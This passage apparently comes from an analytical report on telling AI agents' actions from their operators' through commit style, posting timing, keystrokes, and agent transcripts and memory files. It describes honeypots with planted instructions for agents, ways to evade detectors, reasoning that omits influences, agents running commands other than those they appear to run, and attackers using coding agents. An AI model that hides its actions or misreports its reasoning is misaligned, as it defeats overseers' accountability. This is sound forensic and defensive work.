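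If agents write few of the commits in practice, testing a detector on equal numbers of human and agent commits makes its flags look more reliable than they would be. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the lines that credit an agent, and tested detectors at the real proportions, with agents responsible for 5.9% of recent commits. The best detector found half of the agents' commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged were an agent's. It was therefore about 8 times as likely to flag an agent's commit as a human's (a likelihood ratio of about 8). If the agent wrote half of the commits on the employee's laptop, the same ratio would give an 89% probability that a flagged commit was the agent's. Comparing a commit with the employee's own earlier commits might work better than using a detector trained on other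 people's, but that requires many commits that the employee certainly wrote unaided.

Most of the signal came from long messages and large changes. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people working on the same projects. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size, their main detector's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.54, barely better than chance. An operator could produce the same effect by telling the agent to write short messages. Detection was also poor for agents missing from the training data. One detector that performed well on familiar agents had an AUC of 0.52 on Claude Code when trained without data from that agent.

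Some of the accuracy in such studies comes from labels that agents add to identify themselves. For example, Claude Code ends its commit messages with a line naming Claude as co-author, unless the user changes the setting. *AgenTag* tested the effect of removing these lines, along with links, templates and mentions of the tool's name. The average F1 score for naming the agent fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, but the score for Claude Code fell from 0.72 to 0.45.

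Labels can also be mistaken for style. When credit lines were counted, 84% of the commit messages by Devin, another coding agent, ran over several lines, but only 28% did once those lines were removed. GitHub's Copilot agent often leaves a commit with the template title "Initial plan". When Horikawa and colleagues left such template lines and co-author credits in the data, a detector's AUC for Copilot on commits of similar size rose from 0.74 to 0.91. In spring 2026 fewer of Copilot's commits carried the template, and a detector trained the previous June did much worse on them until the template returned.

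An operator can delete a label crediting the agent to hide its involvement, or type one by hand to blame it. A label is good evidence when nobody had a reason to tamper with it, but that is rarely safe to assume once a dispute has begun. A missing label is even weaker evidence, since Ghaleb found explicit traces of AI tools in 5% of the pull requests that the dataset classed as human.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over authorship that writing style couldn't settle. The maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, calling it likely AI-generated. Over 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI tools had only provided autocompletion, and none of the commits was labeled as an agent's.

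Shell commands offer much less stylistic evidence. No published study appears to have measured how well their style distinguishes agents from people, and a command that deletes a database may be only three words long, which leaves little room for personal habits. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) instead uses the way programs start one another to detect unapproved agents on company computers. Its rule flags a program that both communicates with a language model and has a shell running beneath it, so it misses agents that edit files or call websites without opening a shell.

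### Who worded a text and who ordered it

Even a perfect stylometric test would show only who worded the email. If the agent worded it, the style would be much the same whether or not the employee had asked for the email. Finding that the employee worded it is more informative, because someone who writes an accusation has usually decided to make it. But the agent might still have found an angry draft in the employee's files and sent it without being asked.

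Style can sometimes show that a text came from a model other than the one the agent runs on. Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the employee's agent runs only on a Google model and the email reads like Claude's work, the employee may have pasted it in from another source. This inference is riskier with other companies' models. The three best detectors each attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, perhaps because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's output. Style also can't yet identify exactly which recent model wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

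An agent may also write like its operator because it was told to or, as Luo and colleagues suspect, because it absorbed the operator's habits. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) had models imitate specific human authors. Condrey's detector had an AUC of 0.98 on PAN's 2025 test and 0.89 on the 2026 one, though the tests may differ in other ways. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum. Among the users it knew well and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of its own two imitations to the user in 45% of cases. An agent with access to years of its operator's email has far more to imitate. The test measured whether the imitations fooled a model, so a forensic comparison might still catch them, but a close match with the operator's style is weaker evidence that the operator wrote the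 text when the agent had the operator's emails to learn from.

Desai and colleagues also tried to separate a text's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from its wording. Identifying the source of the ideas comes closer to establishing who decided on the action. When a model had worded a person's ideas, the leading models identified the ideas as human at least 96% of the time. If the email contains a detailed human argument in machine prose, the employee probably supplied the argument. But many of the test texts began as complete human documents that a model then polished or rewrote, and an operator can direct an agent with much less. If the employee typed only "email the customers and blame Sam", the employee would still have made the decision, even though nearly all of the ideas and wording would be the agent's.

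## The timing of actions, keystrokes and pointer movements

A command that deletes a database may be too short to show anyone's style, but a log will usually record when it ran, to the second. An investigator can look at how regularly an account acts, how fast it reacts and whether it ever stops for the night. If a website or the computer recorded key presses and pointer movements, those may also help to tell a person from software.

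### Regular and irregular intervals

Most research on the intervals between agents' actions uses Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit where AI agents post, comment, vote and form communities around topics. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site has over 200,000 verified agents, 2 million posts and 15 million comments, and that Meta bought it in March 2026.

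The OpenClaw framework has a "heartbeat", a scheduler that starts an agent at set times to work through a checklist. Once an agent has installed Moltbook's instructions, it visits the site on this schedule, reads recent posts and decides whether to write one. According to Li, the instructions require at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent following its heartbeat would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person prompting it at irregular times would make those intervals less even.

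To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

If an agent's posts are four hours apart on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, the coefficient of variation is 0.25. Dividing by the mean lets investigators compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every week.

Li gathered 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days and calculated the coefficient for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li left out comments, because an agent can reply at any time when another agent mentions it, and dropped intervals under one second as duplicate submissions. Li classified accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%), those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%), and the rest as ambiguous (29.9%).

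Li then traced six of the site's viral themes, including the talk of machine consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, to the accounts that first posted them. None of these accounts was classed as autonomous, which Li presents as evidence that people were responsible for the themes. But Li could classify only four of the six accounts by their timing. Only 15.3% of accounts on the site counted as autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

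### The shutdown as a test

Li had no labelled accounts, so the main check on the method came from an unplanned outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline on January 31, and the site reset every agent's login key before it returned on February 3. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first, and that the coefficient must therefore measure something real about human involvement.

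However, every agent needed a person to log it in again, so its return time depended on how quickly its operator noticed and dealt with the problem. An enthusiast might reconnect an entirely autonomous agent within the hour, while someone who prompts an agent by hand might take a week. The study is also inconsistent about the order of return. In one passage, human-influenced agents come back first, but in another, the autonomous share jumps to 47.9% in the three days after the restart because agents on a heartbeat "required no manual reconfiguration".

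The dates are uncertain too. Li repeatedly describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. Li also counts 101 comments from one group of accounts on February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a spike in activity at about the same time.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown may itself have produced the pattern that Li used it to confirm. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long interval in its record, and Li's description of the calculation doesn't mention removing it. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and for a week afterwards, with a 68-hour gap in the middle, would have a coefficient of about 1.7, well inside the human-influenced range. Even a 44-hour gap would give about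 1.1. Accounts that resumed within six hours of the restart are especially likely to have such a gap, whereas accounts that joined later have none. The early returners could therefore look more irregular than average even if nobody had prompted them.

Li also compared timing with two other possible signs of human influence: the content of the posts, such as promotional language, and the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li suggests that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That may be right, but the timing classification still has little support beyond the evidence from the shutdown.

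### Automated agents with irregular timing

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient on a larger Moltbook collection, and their result is hard to reconcile with Li's interpretation. Of the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of a 40-day period, 99 were irregular, yet these accounts were plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The accounts typically acted in rapid bursts followed by long silences, which makes the standard deviation large relative to the mean.

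| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | The 100 most active that were still running |
| Actions counted | Posts only | Posts and comments |
| Intervals under one second | Removed | Kept (26% of all intervals) |
| Threshold for "irregular" | Above 1.0 | 0.7 or above |
| Share irregular | 54.8% | 99% |
| Interpretation of irregular timing | A person was prompting the agent | Software was acting in bursts |

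The two studies counted different actions, so their figures don't directly contradict each other. Comments tend to come in bursts, which is partly why Li left them out. The busiest accounts are also unlikely to be typical. But automation can also make posting irregular. Suppose an agent runs every four hours and automatically publishes three posts, six minutes apart. The intervals repeat as 6, 6 and 228 minutes, with a mean of 80 minutes and a standard deviation of about 105, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.3. Li's rule would class this agent as human-influenced even though no human had intervened.

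An agent can fail the test without posting in bursts. On each visit to Moltbook, it decides whether to post. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71, which is ambiguous, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to score below 0.5. The schedule can also vary. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote Moltbook instructions that call for a visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, and they found six changes to the site's instruction files over 40 days. Agents fetch new copies of those files, so an agent's rhythm can change without its operator doing anything.

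An operator can just as easily produce the opposite error without trying to imitate a schedule. Someone who types a prompt every morning between 8:30 and 9:30 will generate intervals close to 24 hours and a coefficient well below 0.1, which Li's rule would class as autonomous.

A low coefficient is therefore fairly good evidence that something happens on a schedule, but a high one is poor evidence that a person was involved. Nobody has measured how poor that evidence is. Researchers could do so by applying Li's cut-offs to agents whose history is known, such as the thirteen that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook for a week. A scheduler started each agent about 400 times with a fixed one-sentence instruction. Researchers would also need a matching group of agents that people prompted by hand.

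Timing can be more convincing when it connects several accounts. Li found four accounts that together wrote 32% of the comments collected in the study's first ten days. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together so often, so a common script probably ran all four. Such evidence would help a victim of hostile requests from several accounts work out whether they had one source, but it wouldn't identify that source. Even the number of people behind these four accounts is unclear. Li first attributes them to a single human controller, but then reports that their comments were more varied than usual and allows that there may have been several operators.

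### Reaction speed and response delays

For a single disputed action, speed is often more useful than regularity, because typing speed limits how fast a person can act. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook posts, describes an account called Dominus that published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Someone typing 120 words a minute would need about a minute to write it. Software must therefore have submitted the comment, although a person could have written the text beforehand.

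Security researchers have used reaction speed to find AI agents among ordinary attackers on honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable computers put online to attract attacks. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions addressed to language models in places where an attacker would see them, such as the login message. A conventional attack script would not respond to an instruction to enter a particular command. A person might obey it, but would need several seconds to read it and type. In the researchers' tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

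Over about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which only eight looked like the work of AI agents. Reworr and Volkov describe one session in which the attacker followed the hidden instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. In another, the attacker also followed the instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands. They thought this attacker was probably a person who had happened to comply, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent.

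Response speed could only separate people from software here, since most of the ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds. The hidden instruction separated agents from scripts, but that technique is becoming less reliable. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train agents to reject planted instructions. Their decoys instead make an attacker do something revealing to get what it wants, such as writing a short report before receiving a password. Some decoys also hold a request open and record how long the attacker's software waits before giving up, which reveals a time limit set by the agent framework.

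With these methods, Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and, in a separate test, the right framework out of four 92% of the time. Such a result could help clear someone. If the employee's agent runs on one framework and the attack shows signs of another, a different agent was probably responsible. A match is weaker evidence, because many people use the same model and framework.

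The pauses between an agent's actions can also help to identify its model, because models differ in how long they take to respond and how much that time varies. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out research and shopping tasks on live websites and trained classifiers to recognise each model from its actions. F1 scores ranged from 45% for the least recognisable model to 96% for the most, compared with about 7% for guessing. Timing was the most informative type of evidence. But classifiers trained on agents in one framework were close to useless on agents in another. Training on both frameworks brought the average F1 score back to between 74% and 81%.

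A slow action is much weaker evidence of a person than a very fast one is of software, because software can easily slow down. The 1.7-second figure comes from a 2024 model, and many newer models reason for much longer before they act. An operator can also program a delay. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random pauses between actions, their classifier did much worse. It largely recovered after retraining on delayed examples, because it learned to rely on the agent's other habits, such as where it clicked. However, an investigator can retrain a classifier this way only with examples of the same kind of delay.

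Timestamps record when a system processed an action, which may differ from when a person or agent took it. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, inspected the code of Browser Use, an open-source agent, and found that it leaves 18 milliseconds between key presses. The web page recorded an average of about 5 milliseconds, probably because the browser held some key presses back and then delivered them together. Similarly, if a company's server writes incoming commands to its log in batches, an employee's commands could appear too close together for a person to have typed them.

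### Activity through the night

An account that is active at all hours for several days is probably run by software, because a person has to sleep, although several people sharing the account could produce the same pattern. An agent that visits a site every four hours, for example, will make at least two visits between midnight and eight every morning. A 59-hour stretch of activity was part of the evidence in the dispute over a blog post about a Matplotlib maintainer.

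But scheduled tasks also run at night, and a person may have chosen exactly what those tasks do, as with the weekly deletion set up in March. A script with no language model can produce the same record. A lack of night-time activity doesn't point to a person either, since an operator can limit an agent to office hours, and many agents on laptops stop when their owners close the lid.

Activity through the night is also better evidence about an account than about a single action. Suppose the employee's account runs tests every hour of the night. Software clearly uses the account, but the database disappeared at 3:12 in the afternoon, when both the employee and the agent could have been working. The base rate should therefore come from the account's afternoon commands, since using the night-time log would greatly exaggerate the chance that the agent was responsible.

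### Measuring keystrokes and pointer movements

Keystrokes can be timed in much finer detail than a log of commands provides. A script in a web page or a monitoring program can record when each key goes down and comes up, then calculate how long the typist held it and how much time passed before the next key. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), which advises researchers on detecting AI-generated answers in online studies, also suggests tracking how often participants use the backspace key, how fast the pointer moves and where it pauses or hovers.

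Researchers originally used such measurements mainly to tell one person from another. Wang and colleagues take their definitions of typing measures from TypeNet, a 2021 system by Acien and colleagues that compares two typing samples to determine whether the same person produced them. TypeNet had an equal error rate of 2.2% on physical keyboards and 9.2% on touchscreens. At the threshold that gives the 2.2% rate, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 44 (97.8 divided by 2.2) in favour of the same typist.

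If someone typed the deletion command, this kind of comparison could help show whether it was the employee or a thief with the employee's password. The investigator would need earlier recordings of the employee's typing and enough keystrokes from the disputed session, which a three-word command wouldn't provide. The error rate also comes from comparisons between people, so it doesn't measure how often software that imitates typing would pass as the employee.

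### Telling browser agents from people

Browser agents operate websites through the same pages that people use, so they are well suited to this kind of measurement. Wang and colleagues built a test website and had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. The agents entered text in very different ways.

| Agent | How it entered text | Average time between keys | Average time holding a key |
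|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | Key presses | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Skyvern | Key presses for up to 20 characters, the rest filled in directly | 10 ms | 11 ms |
| Manus | Key presses | 1 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled in directly, or key presses if told to type | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasted | – | – |

By comparison, someone typing 120 words a minute leaves about 100 milliseconds between keys. The students' timing also varied far more than any agent's, and they often pressed a key before releasing the previous one. When an agent clicked, its pointer jumped straight to the target, whereas a student's pointer moved across the page and left a continuous trail of positions.

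A classifier using typing, scrolling and pointer movements identified whether a person or one of the seven agents produced each session, with an F1 score of 0.999. When Wang and colleagues tested it on tasks missing from its training data, it scored only between 0.63 and 0.80. In some of these mistakes it will have confused one agent with another, which matters less if the investigator only wants to know whether a person or an agent was acting. Adding technical details about the browser, such as its screen size and fonts, raised the scores on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the students were using their own computers, and those details would help much less in separating an employee from an agent that runs on the same laptop, possibly in the same browser.

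Detectors in everyday use may be much less accurate. When Wang and colleagues also turned on the free AI-blocking tools of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, the tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identified itself. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to distinguish human visitors from bots and then tested them on 1,025 sessions by a Claude agent. Three of the detectors classed between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human, while the fourth classed none of them as human.

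After Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third category and trained new detectors on examples, they caught every agent session, including 524 in which the agent's pointer followed paths recorded from real people. The human examples came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, so the detectors might only have learned to tell the tasks apart. To check this, the researchers removed every measurement that depended on the task, such as typing speed, and the detectors still caught all the agents.

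Choudhary and colleagues could identify AI agents by the mouse input from Playwright, a library that programs use to control a browser. Playwright issues a click as a command, so the page doesn't receive the stream of small movements that come from a physical mouse, and the time between pressing and releasing the button hardly varies. The researchers had expected to identify the agents by the pauses while the model was processing, but they could discard those measurements and still detect every agent.

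The detectors had therefore learned to recognise the software that operates the browser, regardless of what chooses the actions. If the employee had written a Playwright script to delete the database, with no AI involved, it would probably have left similar traces. The study can't show whether its detectors would tell such a script from an agent, because its bots were simulated. It also left out agents that control the mouse through the operating system, and detecting those would probably require different methods.

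Whether an existing agent looks human can depend on what the investigator measures. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) counted key presses and pointer movements per session and described one agent, Skyvern, as human-like. But Skyvern types about ten times as fast as a very good typist, so its keystroke timing distinguishes it from a person. Deliberate imitation is harder to detect. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that released detectors now classify purpose-built imitation as human, though the timing between its actions still differs from people's.

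### Actions that leave no keystrokes

All of these methods need input from a real or simulated keyboard or pointer, which many agents don't use. Online services and databases usually offer an interface for programs, called an API, that accepts a complete instruction in a single message. The agent's framework sends "delete this database" as one request, with a credential attached. The server can record when the request arrived and which account sent it, but there are no keystrokes or pointer movements to record.

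A coding agent's shell commands reach a laptop's operating system without any key presses. If the employee's company had been recording keystrokes on the laptop and found none around 3:12, that would be good evidence that the employee hadn't typed the command there. The employee could still have pasted it with the mouse, started a saved script earlier or used another machine. Without such a recording, the lack of keystrokes in the database server's log isn't evidence either way, since the server wouldn't have received them even if the employee had typed every letter.

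Text entered on a website can also lack keystroke timing. Three of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested pasted their text, and people paste too. If the email blaming the employee's colleague appeared in the message window all at once, keystroke timing can't help determine who wrote it.

Keystroke and pointer records could still provide evidence about who decided on the deletion if the agent had to ask for approval first. Suppose the agent displayed the command at 3:11:50 and the laptop recorded the pointer being moved by hand to the "approve" button eight seconds later. Somebody at the laptop then very probably approved the deletion, even though the agent ran it. The investigator would also need the agent's record of what it had asked, because the pointer recording wouldn't identify which command was on the screen.

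## Records kept by the agent's own software

An agent's framework usually stores a transcript of each session, which records the messages, model output, tool calls and tool results in order. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,265 sessions by 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both agents save transcripts by default, timestamp every entry and include the full text of each command. If the employee's agent deleted the customer database, its transcript should show the command and often the request that led to it.

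*Codex Red*, a two-part report by the security company Huntress, describes a case from March 2026 in which analysts used such records to separate an agent's commands from those of attackers. At least two groups of attackers had broken into a Linux machine on which a developer was using Codex to build web applications and diagnose problems with the machine. Huntress's monitoring software flagged some of Codex's commands as suspicious because they chained several operations into one line, as attackers' commands often do. To identify the source of the commands, the analysts read Codex's session logs and chat history and matched the timestamps. For example, the developer had told Codex at 15:07 on March 19, "My fans are running very loud". Huntress calls this context essential, though collecting it took a lot of time.

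### How Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert studied which files an investigator should look for on a computer that runs OpenClaw. They first read the program's source code to see where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk is easy to copy, and performed one action at a time, such as sending the agent a message, adding a calendar event, or having the agent start a subagent (a second agent that takes on part of a task).

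The researchers copied the disk before and after each action. A program compared the two copies and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, moved or changed. After filtering out the operating system's routine activity, the researchers opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had done. Investigators in real cases can go straight to the files this comparison identified, without repeating it.

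Almost all of those files are in one hidden folder in the user's home directory, and the runtime logs are in a temporary folder elsewhere.

| Record | What it contains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, model output, tool calls and results | Deleting a session removes it from the index, though the renamed file stays on disk |
| Scheduled-task files | Each task's instructions and timing, and a history of its runs | The actions themselves may be in a separate transcript |
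| Subagent register | Which subagents ran, when and for what task | OpenClaw may remove an entry as soon as the subagent finishes |
| Configuration backups | Earlier settings, such as the model and the permissions | They give only approximate dates for a change |
| Memory files | Facts and preferences that the agent carries between sessions | They show the current contents, which may have changed since the incident |
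| Runtime logs | The start and end of runs and tool calls, and sometimes the available tools | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |

The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. The program was changing quickly, so later versions may keep different records. Gruber and Hilgert also didn't test how well the evidence lasts over long periods.

Overlap between some of the records can expose tampering. Each tool call has an identifier that appears in both the transcript and the runtime log. If a call is in the log but not the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. This check matters because the transcript is an ordinary file on the operator's own computer. Its value as evidence depends on where the entries came from, who could have altered them and how they reached the investigator.

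### Tracing the deletion to its trigger

Suppose the employee's agent runs on OpenClaw and the database server recorded the deletion at 3:12:06. The investigator searches the transcripts for a tool call at about that time and finds one containing the deletion command. A later entry with the same identifier records that the command succeeded. If the file is genuine, this is strong evidence that the agent executed the deletion.

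To find out why, the investigator works backwards through the transcript, where each entry refers to its parent entry. The tool call is part of a message from the model, which may also include some of its reasoning, such as that a damaged table is blocking the update and a new database would avoid the problem. The entry before that message is the result of an earlier tool call, which shows that the update failed at 3:12:04. Further back, the agent reads the settings and starts the update. The chain begins at 3:09 with a message labelled "user" that reads "The update keeps failing, please repair it".

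If the employee sent that message through Telegram, OpenClaw will have stored a header with the sender's name, account number and the time. The header identifies the account, but someone else could have been using the employee's phone.

Most chains are short enough to read in full. In Zhu and colleagues' collection, half of all requests led to no more than two tool calls, but the average was 10.8, and one request in ten led to 30 or more. The investigator should read everything between the first message and the command, because a person can add instructions while the agent is working. In Claude Code and Codex, the model receives such a message together with the next tool result. If the employee wrote "just wipe it" at 3:11, the agent was following an order that the 3:09 message didn't contain.

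Some runs don't start with a message from a person. If a schedule triggered the run, the task's history will show when it ran and how it ended, but the investigator still needs to find out who created the task. Agents often create tasks at their operator's request, in which case an earlier transcript should contain both the request and the tool call that set up the task. For the weekly deletion that caused the damage in May, that transcript would be from March, when the employee scheduled it. If no transcript shows how the task was created, somebody may have written it into the file by hand.

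Gruber and Hilgert's four classifications might look like this in the files:

| Classification | Message that started the run | What comes after it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly instructed | "Delete the customer database" | A tool call that deletes it |
| Derived from an ambiguous instruction | "Get rid of the old test data" | Model output that treats the live database as test data, then the deletion |
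| Initiated by the agent | "Repair the update" | A failed repair, model output proposing a clean start, then the deletion |
| Indeterminate | "Do what we discussed this morning" | The deletion, with no surviving record of the morning's discussion |

A single message can establish that the employee ordered the deletion. Showing that the agent initiated it takes much more work, because the investigator has to rule out an instruction in other sessions, scheduled tasks, the configuration or the memory files. If outside content redirected the agent, the order to delete the database would typically appear inside a tool result, such as the text of a web page the agent had fetched.

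The transcript can also contain more than the employee saw. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final text, not the reasoning or the details of tool calls. An entry announcing the deletion therefore doesn't prove that the employee knew about it in time to stop it.

### Gaps and false trails

A message labeled "user" may have been written by another agent. When an agent starts a subagent, it writes a description of the task, which the subagent's transcript stores as a "user" message. An investigator who opened only that transcript might read "delete the customer database and rebuild it" as the human operator's order when the main agent had written it. The investigator can check by finding the tool call that started the subagent in the main agent's transcript. That call contains the task description and the new session's identifier. The session index may also list the parent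 session.

Runtime logs are easy to destroy by accident. OpenClaw deletes old ones whenever it starts up or someone changes its logging settings. If the database disappears on Tuesday and the employee restarts the agent on Thursday to see what went wrong, Tuesday's log will be gone. The investigator will then have lost the best way to check whether someone edited the transcript. An investigator should copy the disk before anyone touches the agent.

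Even an intact transcript doesn't show everything the model received. OpenClaw adds some memory files to the text it sends to the model, but it doesn't store the full text. It sometimes keeps a list of the included files and their lengths, but Gruber and Hilgert found this list unreliable because it may be missing or describe only the most recent state.

In long sessions, the framework replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary when the text approaches the model's limit. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this happened in 9.7% of sessions, based on sudden drops in the amount of text sent to the model. Suppose the employee wrote "never touch the live database" at noon and the summary left it out. The transcript could still show that the employee had forbidden the deletion, even though the warning was no longer in the model's context when the agent ran the command at 3:12.

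A person can also change an agent's memory without leaving a tool record, because the memory files are plain text. The transcript keeps the agent's own edits, which it makes with a tool. But the employee could open a memory file in a text editor at 2:30, add "if the update fails, delete the database and start again", and remove the line at 4:00. The transcript would then make the database deletion look like the agent's own idea. The file's modification time might show that the file changed at 4:00, but it would not show the removed text.

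Such an edit is easier to miss in some files than in others. OpenClaw's standing instructions tell the agent to read its two latest daily memory logs at the start of a session. The agent reads them with a tool, so the transcript should preserve what they contained at the time. OpenClaw inserts the main memory file directly into the standing instructions, which leaves no similar copy. An investigator who has the operator's computer may therefore still not find the private instruction central to the MoltbookTraces argument.

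The investigator also can't settle the question by sending the agent the same request again. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited its heartbeat checklist. They attribute such differences to randomness in the model's output, changes in the memory files and other context between runs, and different responses from outside services. Some systems let researchers fix the random choices by setting a number called a seed. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex don't offer this setting, so nobody can replay one of their sessions exactly.

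Investigators can still estimate how often the agent would take the harmful action unprompted by running the task repeatedly. If the agent deletes a test copy of the database in 30 of 100 attempts to repair the update, it quite plausibly did so unprompted the first time. If it never does, a hidden instruction becomes more likely, but the investigator may have failed to recreate the original context, or the deletion may have been a rare event that 100 attempts happened to miss.

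### The agent's explanation of itself

Conventional software doesn't record why it did something, but an agent's transcript may contain the model's reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert describe this reasoning as the closest available approximation to the agent's intent. It would be especially useful for telling a derived action from an initiated one, since it might show how the model interpreted the instruction "repair the update".

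Investigators often get only part of the model's reasoning. OpenClaw stores whatever the model vendor sends, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary and encrypted data that investigators can't read. Gruber and Hilgert nevertheless found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and informative. The reasoning text was encrypted in the Claude Code and Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues examined.

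Even a complete record of a model's reasoning may omit what influenced the model. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

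Young extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. It also depended on the type of hint. The rate was 53.9% for hints that relied on models' tendency to agree with people and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

These figures suggest that the absence of any instruction from an agent's reasoning is only weak evidence that the agent acted on its own. Suppose a hidden instruction influenced the deletion, and that such instructions appear in the reasoning 53.9% of the time. The instruction would then be missing from the reasoning in about 46% of cases. Assume that if there was no instruction, the reasoning would never mention one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.46, so finding no mention lowers the probability of a hidden instruction from 50% to about 32%.

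The calculation is only a rough guide, because answering multiple-choice questions is very different from repairing a server, and newer models may behave differently. The measurements also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 answers by three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A model's answer to its user may be even less complete than its reasoning. Young searched for keywords that indicated an acknowledgement and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. An agent's closing message to the employee is therefore a poor substitute for its reasoning, although it may be the only readable explanation.

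Reasoning that mentions an instruction is more useful because the investigator can check it. If the model wrote that the employee wanted a clean start whenever an update failed, the messages and memory files may show where that idea came from. Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can still help people monitor a model even if it doesn't fully match the computation behind the answer.

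The employee might instead ask the agent afterwards why it deleted the database, and offer the reply as a confession. The reply deserves very little weight, because the model has no separate memory of making the decision and composes an explanation from whatever part of the transcript it receives. The wording of the question can also shape the reply, so an employee who asks "You did that on your own, didn't you?" may well get a yes. Young cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested.

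An agent's account of what it did can also be wrong. In the Huntress case, Codex treated its clean-up as successful, but a second attacker had already regained control before it finished, by routes Codex had never checked. A transcript may also show a different command from the one the agent ran. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation group carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had successfully tested ways to run a different command from the one they appeared to run.

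### What an attacker's prompts revealed

In 2026, transcripts from a hacked server showed in unusual detail how a person and two AI agents had divided the decisions behind a series of crimes. The security research group OALABS, also known as OpenAnalysis, first reported them in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. An attacker had taken over the server and was using it to break into other organisations. Before cleaning up the server, its owner copied the attacker's working folder, which contained complete installations of Claude Code and Codex.

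The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions, along with other files documenting break-ins at 14 or more companies. The sessions included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the requests that safeguards blocked, and what OALABS calls the model's "internal monologue". It isn't clear how this fits with Zhu and colleagues' finding that Claude Code and Codex encrypt their reasoning. The sessions may have come from different versions of the agents, or OALABS may be referring to summaries of the reasoning.

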